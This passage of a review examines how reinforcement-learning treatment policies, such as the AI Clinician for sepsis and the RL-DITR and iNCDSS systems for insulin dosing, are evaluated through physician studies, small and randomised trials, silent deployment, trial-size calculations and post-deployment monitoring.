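*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 19 of the same physicians, who had worn eye-tracking glasses. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the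 full simulation study, the physicians also did not look at the chart or monitor more often when the advice was unsafe, as they might have if they had been trying to work out what was wrong.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. The study had too small a sample to rule out a useful difference, and it had no comparison group without explanations. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no special clue to the error. Better explanations might have helped more.

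An earlier experiment did include such a comparison. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for written cases with no advice, with other doctors' doses, or with an AI recommendation, either alone or with an explanation listing the patient features behind it. The recommendation moved fluid doses by 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with the explanation, and vasopressor doses by 0.05 µg/kg/min either way. The explanation therefore made little difference to how far doctors followed the advice, though the experiment did not test whether it helped them recognise bad advice.

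How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict how much they looked at them in the simulation experiment, or how closely they followed the advice in the experiment with written cases. Doctors calling an explanation helpful in a survey is therefore little evidence that it makes a system safer.

### Following part of the advice

Physicians in the simulation made a yes-or-no decision about stopping a treatment, but doctors often accept only part of what a system recommends. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, using a version of the AI Clinician rebuilt with data from 18,143 MIMIC-IV patients. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimated this version's value at 83.8, close to the 80 to 90 reported for the original on MIMIC-III in 2018 and well below the 99.5 in the hazard study.

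Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they worked through four real cases in a program called the AI Clinician Explorer. They saw the AI's advice for only three of the four cases. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted it completely in some cases and rejected it completely in others, while two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, adapted it, for example by taking the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, changing the amount, or delaying one of the treatments. One planned to start with fluids and add the recommended vasopressor only if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours.

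Clinicians made the recommended choice for both treatments 42% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and 33% of the time when they did not. With the advice, they agreed with the choice most senior physicians had made without AI 50% of the time, compared with 63% without it. Of the 36 decisions that differed from that majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's advice. The sample was too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but they suggest that advice can lead doctors to a treatment that neither the program nor their colleagues would have chosen.

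Partial acceptance is a problem for retrospective evaluation. The estimate of 83.8 is for a policy that clinicians follow at every step, so it does not apply when they give the recommended fluids now and the vasopressor two hours later. Hazard counts have the same limitation, because two recommended doses might be reasonable together while one of them alone leaves the patient undertreated.

Explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful but did not noticeably change how often they followed it. Of those who rejected advice, eleven wanted to check something at the bedside that the AI had no data on, such as whether raising the patient's legs improved blood flow, which helps predict the response to fluids. Others objected that the advice departed from guidelines or their own practice. One said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Some studies suggest that early vasopressors help,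 however, so this clinician might have rejected an improvement.

### Telling an error from an improvement

A policy can improve on current practice only by sometimes recommending something different. This creates what Festor and colleagues call a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system's advice might be better on average but wrong for a particular patient, and the doctor may have no way of knowing when it is wrong. Habli and colleagues point out that if doctors work out every case for themselves, the system adds little, but if they accept its advice without checking it, they are no longer a safeguard.

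Suppose a policy disagrees with doctors in 100 cases, and its advice is better than their plan in 60 and worse in 40. Doctors who reject 80% of both the better and the worse advice will accept 12 improvements and 8 errors. They prevent most of the harm but also lose most of the benefit, and 40% of the advice they accept is still wrong. Overriding the system lowers that percentage only if doctors reject errors at a higher rate than improvements.

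The physicians in the simulation distinguished safe from unsafe advice. If doctors accepted advice at the same rates, they would accept about 43 of the 60 improvements and only 7 of the 40 errors. But the researchers defined "safe" and "unsafe" by what specialists would find acceptable. A real improvement on standard care might look unsafe to most specialists, and they might then stop it nearly as often as a real error.

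A hospital would also learn little about the system's errors by counting overrides. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, roughly the retrained policy's rate, the simulation's percentages imply that doctors would stop 17 unsafe and 284 safe recommendations out of every 1,000. About 19 out of 20 overrides would therefore concern safe advice. Overriding safe advice need not harm patients, because the doctor's own plan may be just as good.

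Hazard rules and doctors also tend to catch the same mistakes. The unsafe advice in the simulation consisted of extreme doses, which the four hazards also describe. Adding a doctor to an automatic check may therefore provide less extra protection than one might expect from the 83% figure. Doctors add most when they have information the program lacks, for example that a patient has fluid in the lungs. Recording why doctors reject advice would help separate those cases from ones in which the advice was merely unusual.

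When the advice is merely unusual, finding out whether it is better requires evidence about patient outcomes, because neither the doctor's judgement nor a hazard rule can show this. Several clinicians in the Explorer study said they would want to see such evidence before trusting the system.

Imperial College London planned two further studies of the AI Clinician in London hospitals. In the first, a silent deployment described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the software would process live patient data without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty intensive-care clinicians reviewed batches of data from that study. The second would display advice at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants in total, to prepare for a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy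 of the registry record, gives the second study's planned completion date as June 2023 but lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023.

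## Trials in patients: insulin titration and adaptive treatment

Learned policies for insulin dosing have come closer to proper trials than those for sepsis treatment, partly because results appear sooner. A dose before breakfast affects blood glucose within hours, while survival after sepsis may not be clear for weeks. RL-DITR is a learned policy that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe its development, from work on old records to a small trial at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

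### How RL-DITR learned to dose insulin

Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 inpatients from two Shanghai hospitals. They divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime. Ward staff usually measure glucose and give insulin around meals, so these periods probably distort the records less than four-hour steps do in intensive care.

A *patient model* learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin, and the policy then trained on courses that this model generated. Training minimised the sum of three terms:

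$$L=L_{\text{recorded}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{generated}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The terms $L_{\text{recorded}}$ and $L_{\text{generated}}$ favour doses that led to high rewards in the records and in the generated courses. The imitation term penalises differences from the doses clinicians gave, which keeps the policy close to current practice.

The reward for each glucose reading runs from −1 to 1. Every reading below 3.9 mmol/L scores −1, so a slightly low reading of 3.8 gets the same score as a reading of 2.0, which the later trial would have counted as severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). The average reward is therefore a poor measure of the most important harm from insulin.

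On held-out patients, the patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0). A patient with a predicted glucose of 5.5 could easily have an actual glucose of 3.4, below the target range. A held-out test can measure this error only for the doses that doctors chose.

The policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units on held-out patients and 1.20 units on an external test set. This small difference measures agreement with clinicians, although Wang and colleagues present it as superior dosing. They also found that glucose control was best among patients whose doses were close to the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues had already reproduced this pattern in sepsis with random doses. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) ranked the policy above the alternatives, but that ranking relies on the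 usual assumptions about support and confounding.

### Experts, then patients

The next four stages involved far fewer patients.

| Stage | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, development hospital | 40 | 15 doctors | Average difference from an expert panel's dose: 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior doctors, 0.95 for senior doctors |
| Past cases, another hospital | 45 | Plans by the patients' own doctors | Experts preferred RL-DITR's plan in 64% of comparisons |
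| Use at the bedside | 20 | None | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at a second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 | None | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The 64% apparently comes from three experts who each compared 40 pairs of plans without knowing which source each plan came from. If the experts mostly agreed, the result carries about as much information as 40 independent judgements, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 79%. When the experts rated each plan separately for safety, effectiveness and acceptability, the two sources scored about the same.

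The experts also worked at Zhongshan Hospital, which had supplied part of the training data, while the doctors they were judging worked elsewhere. Their preference may partly reflect their own department's way of dosing. They were also predicting what each plan would do to a patient's glucose, and nobody had tried the system's plans on these patients.

In the bedside stage, the software read live hospital data, and endocrinologists could use its plans to treat patients. Adoption was much higher at the second review, at least two weeks after the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. The doctors seem to have reviewed the same 40 plans both times, so the advice had not improved. By the second review, they may also have known how the patients had fared. Growing trust helps doctors benefit from good advice, but it would also make bad advice more dangerous.

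### Sixteen patients for five days

The feasibility trial ran from June to October 2022. The patients had poorly controlled diabetes and were in hospital to bring their glucose down. The system recommended insulin doses for up to five days, and a doctor confirmed or rejected the plan twice a day. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

As average glucose fell, the share of time patients spent in the target range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24. Time below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, or high glucose with ketosis, a build-up of acids that can signal a serious lack of insulin.

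Without a control group, the trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from the software. All the patients ate standard hospital meals and were under the care of specialists who would have adjusted their insulin anyway. Average glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR, which is about the drop that Wang and colleagues had assumed, when planning the trial, that clinicians' adjustments would produce.

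The absence of serious harm is weak evidence because the trial was so small. If each patient has the same risk $p$ of a serious event, the probability of seeing none in 16 patients is $(1-p)^{16}$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx0.17$$

The true risk could therefore be as high as 17%. This limit applies to the system when supervised by doctors, who rejected about one recommendation in ten. The rejected recommendations may have been the dangerous ones.

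### A randomised trial of a different insulin system

Researchers from the same hospital also ran a controlled trial of a different machine-learning system, iNCDSS, so the result does not directly support RL-DITR. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin doses either recommended by iNCDSS or chosen by senior endocrinologists.

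Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the system was not worse than the doctors by more than a preset margin of 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval is 39 fewer minutes a day in range, so the system met this standard, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors.

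The comparison is fairly trustworthy because, although doctors knew which patients were in which group, a glucose sensor measured the main outcome and the doctors did not use its readings to choose doses. Patients whose doses came from senior doctors had glucose in range nearly three-quarters of the time, so good control during a short stay on such a ward, as in the RL-DITR trial, is not evidence that software was responsible.

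Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. With 75 patients assigned to iNCDSS, the upper limit on the risk is about 4%, much lower than 17% but still high for a treatment that millions of people use.

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial was close to a test of the software's own doses. The high rate could mean that the advice was good or that doctors had stopped checking it carefully. The glucose results make it less likely that doctors carelessly accepted bad advice, at least for common errors.

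Senior endocrinologists set a high standard for comparison, but their patients need the software least. Patients on general wards might benefit more. However, Ying and colleagues excluded patients with severe infections or planned surgery, and they caution that the trial did not cover patients taking steroids. Such patients are common on general wards, and their glucose is harder to control.

### Other prospective studies

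Frost and colleagues found three prospective human studies in their review: the RL-DITR trial, the deep brain stimulation study by Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), and the incontinence pilot by Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026). The brain stimulation data came at regular intervals, so that study did not have to fit irregular records into time steps.

A broader definition of AI brings in a few more trials. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials of insulin systems published between 2020 and 2025, including the iNCDSS trial. They conclude that the systems are safe and feasible, but note that the trials were small and short. For some of the systems, the evidence is too weak to support calling them safe. In one trial, six participants used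 an automated insulin system for a week. Even if none of them had a serious event, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the risk would be 39%.

That small trial does include a retrospective test that worked well. A compact neural network had replaced the system's original control program, and the researchers compared the two programs' doses on past data. In 99% of cases, the small automatic doses differed by less than 0.032 units. Past data are enough to check whether one program reproduces another, but this comparison doesn't test whether the doses are good for patients.

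Longer trials can measure HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes. One group received weekly dose recommendations from an app, and the other used a non-adaptive calculator. HbA1c fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the adaptive system (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75), and no one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial does not show how the system would compare with a specialist.

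Conversational systems can also adjust treatment over several weeks. Healio (2023) reported on a voice assistant that helped adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their long-acting insulin under a doctor's supervision. These patients reached their best dose in 15 days, sooner than patients receiving standard care, and were more likely to achieve good blood sugar control. Part of the benefit may come from frequent contact, because an assistant at home can change a dose more often than a clinic can arrange appointments. A trial could test this by having nurses call the comparison group equally often.

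Large language models could do similar work, but the sepsis policies that Lee et al. built with one have only been evaluated retrospectively. Zhao points out that a language interface adds a layer of translation between the goals of treatment and the final recommendation, which needs its own validation.

### What silent deployment can find

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy as a ladder with six rungs:

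1. The decision problem makes clinical sense.
2. The data can support the comparison.
3. The policy has a good estimated value.
4. The estimate survives stress tests.
5. The policy helps in prospective use.
6. It continues to help after deployment.

Each level of evaluation depends on the levels below it but does not replace them. For prospective work, Zhao recommends moving from silent deployment to limited decision support and then to controlled trials, as far as the risk allows.

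In a silent deployment, like the one planned for the AI Clinician in London, the system runs on live data but the treating doctors do not see its advice. This exposes faults that are hidden in archived data, such as laboratory results recorded at the time the blood was drawn, before any live system could have had them.

Before deploying RL-DITR, Wang and colleagues simulated missing data by discarding glucose readings at random. On a real ward, readings go missing for specific reasons, such as a patient being away for a scan and not having eaten. A silent deployment would show how often this happens and whether the policy then makes absurd recommendations.

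Sepsis adds another difficulty because a live system has to identify when the illness began without data on what happened next. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers in a study of three hospitals agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases, even with the complete chart. A policy whose advice depends on the hours since onset could receive quite different inputs at different hospitals.

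Silent deployment, like held-out records, cannot show the effect of following the policy's advice, because doctors choose the treatment in both cases. If the policy recommends 12 units of insulin and the doctor gives 8, the next glucose reading reflects the 8 units, and adding more patients does not change this.

### Supervised use and randomisation

Once doctors can see the advice, researchers can find out whether it arrives before the dose is due, whether anyone reads it and which recommendations doctors reject. Zhao advises deciding in advance when doctors may override the policy and how the study will analyse overrides. Simulated wards can test responses to deliberately dangerous advice, but only real use shows how doctors respond to the system's actual mistakes during ordinary work.

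Wang and colleagues cite DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, as a basis for their stepwise approach. Following a reporting guideline makes a study easier to judge, but it is not evidence that the system works. Even a well-reported study cannot estimate the effect on patients without a control group.

If a trial randomly chooses which patients' doctors receive the system's advice, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including factors the database doesn't record. The usual analysis compares everyone assigned to the system with everyone assigned to ordinary care, whether or not doctors followed the advice. Counting only the patients whose doctors followed it would reintroduce confounding, because doctors have reasons for overriding the advice. For example, they might reject high insulin doses mainly for frail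 patients, so the patients still counted would be healthier.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 30% of patients die under ordinary care and researchers hope that a policy will reduce this to 27%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.30\times0.70+0.27\times0.73\bigr]}{(0.30-0.27)^2}\approx3{,}550$$

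or 7,100 patients in total. The VASSPR vasopressin trial, with a target of 2,050, could detect a fall from 30% to about 24.5% with the same power, even if its design were as efficient as randomising individual patients.

A trial can need far more patients if doctors override the policy's advice. If they reject half of the advice that would have helped, mortality might fall only to 28.5%, and each group would need about 14,400 patients. Assigning whole wards instead of individuals stops doctors from applying what they learn in one group to patients in the other, but it also requires more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the total number needed roughly doubles.

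The iNCDSS trial needed far fewer patients because every patient supplied a continuous measurement, and the margin of 6 points was half the standard deviation that Ying and colleagues expected. However, glucose control over five days only partly indicates whether patients will live longer or have fewer complications.

Rare harms take the largest trials to detect. To put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risk of a serious event, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 patients and see no such events. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 patients in each group. Few trials of a treatment policy will be that large, so some harms can be detected only after hospitals adopt the system.

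### Policies that learn during a trial

RL-DITR did not learn from the patients in its trial. When a treatment carries little risk, such as messages encouraging exercise, a program can try different actions on participants and learn from their responses. HeartSteps, a series of studies of phone messages about physical activity, helped establish a suitable design, the *micro-randomised trial*.

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person at every decision, perhaps several times a day, rather than once as in a conventional trial. If the person is available, the program sends a message with a known probability and records what happens soon afterwards. It sends nothing at unsuitable times, such as while the person is driving.

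Suppose 40 people have five possible message times a day for six weeks and are available for 80% of them. The trial then contains 6,720 randomised decisions. If participants walk an average of 250 steps in the half-hour after a message and 220 in the half-hour after a random decision to send nothing, the estimated short-term effect of a message is 30 steps. If the probability $p$ of sending a message varies, each message is weighted by $1/p$ and each decision to send nothing by $1/(1-p)$.

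These are importance weights without the two worst problems of hospital records. Researchers know the behaviour policy exactly because they programmed it, and no hidden reason can have influenced the choice. Policies are still difficult to evaluate over long courses, because hardly anyone's messages will match a given policy throughout. Micro-randomisation is therefore much better at measuring the immediate effect of a message than the value of a whole policy. Zhao adds that repeated messages can become a burden or lose their effect, and that a short-term response may not lead to better health.

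The probabilities can also change as results come in, so that participants receive more of what seems to work, but this risks abandoning an effective option too early. If a message raises the chance of a walk from 30% to 40%, the first five messages still have an 8% chance of all failing ($0.6^5\approx0.08$). A program that then stopped sending the message would collect no more data to correct the mistake. Keeping every probability above a minimum, such as 10%, ensures that the data keep coming.

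When a policy learns during a trial, a technical fault can also affect later treatment. If a step counter loses its connection and the program records zero steps, the message sent before the gap will look useless. The next update may then reduce messages for other participants. Researchers need to check throughout the trial that data arrive before each update and that the program uses the probabilities it records. They also need a fixed rule to fall back on when an update fails.

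Randomising people to a learning program or to ordinary messages instead tests whether the whole system helps. The *Reinforcement Learning in Diabetes Mellitus Trial*, a completed pilot study from Brigham and Women's Hospital, developed text messages that adapt to how each person responds, to help people with type 2 diabetes take their medication. A planned trial, *Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging*, will compare tailored messages with untailored ones in a community health centre and measure clinical outcomes as well as medication use.

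None of this transfers easily to intensive care. Zhao notes that rapid randomisation that is acceptable for a phone message could be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

### Drift and updates after deployment

A policy that passes a trial can still become less safe later. Nguyen and colleagues list changes in documentation, clinical practice, patients and monitoring equipment as causes of declining performance. For example, a new glucose meter that reads slightly high would lead a policy to recommend slightly too much insulin, even though the program had not changed.

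Zhao recommends tracking the policy's recommendations, overrides, data quality, and outcomes, overall and in subgroups. Large changes should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system, or a new prospective evaluation. A sudden rise in recommended doses can reveal a faulty input within days, while a small increase in deaths may take years to detect and could have other causes. Continuing to randomly assign a small share of patients to ordinary care would give a much clearer comparison, provided there is still real doubt about which is better.

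Successful deployment also leaves few cases in the new records where doctors chose a different treatment, as in the radiotherapy example. If doctors followed iNCDSS for years as closely as they did in its trial, hospitals would have almost no data for off-policy evaluation of a replacement.

Trial results may not apply to a policy that has since been updated. The RL-DITR trial tested one version, and Wang and colleagues are already collecting information about diet for a later one. A sensible first step is to run both versions on the same records and have clinicians review the cases where they disagree. This review can catch obvious errors but cannot show which version leads to better outcomes.

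A randomised comparison of two versions of a policy can be much smaller if it includes only patients for whom the versions disagree. Suppose they differ for one patient in ten, and the new version reduces those patients' mortality from 30% to 27%. If mortality is 30% for everyone else, the overall rate falls only to 29.7%. A trial that enrolled everyone would then need about 365,000 patients in each group. A trial that ran both versions silently and randomised a patient only when the two versions' advice first differed would need about 3,550 in each group.
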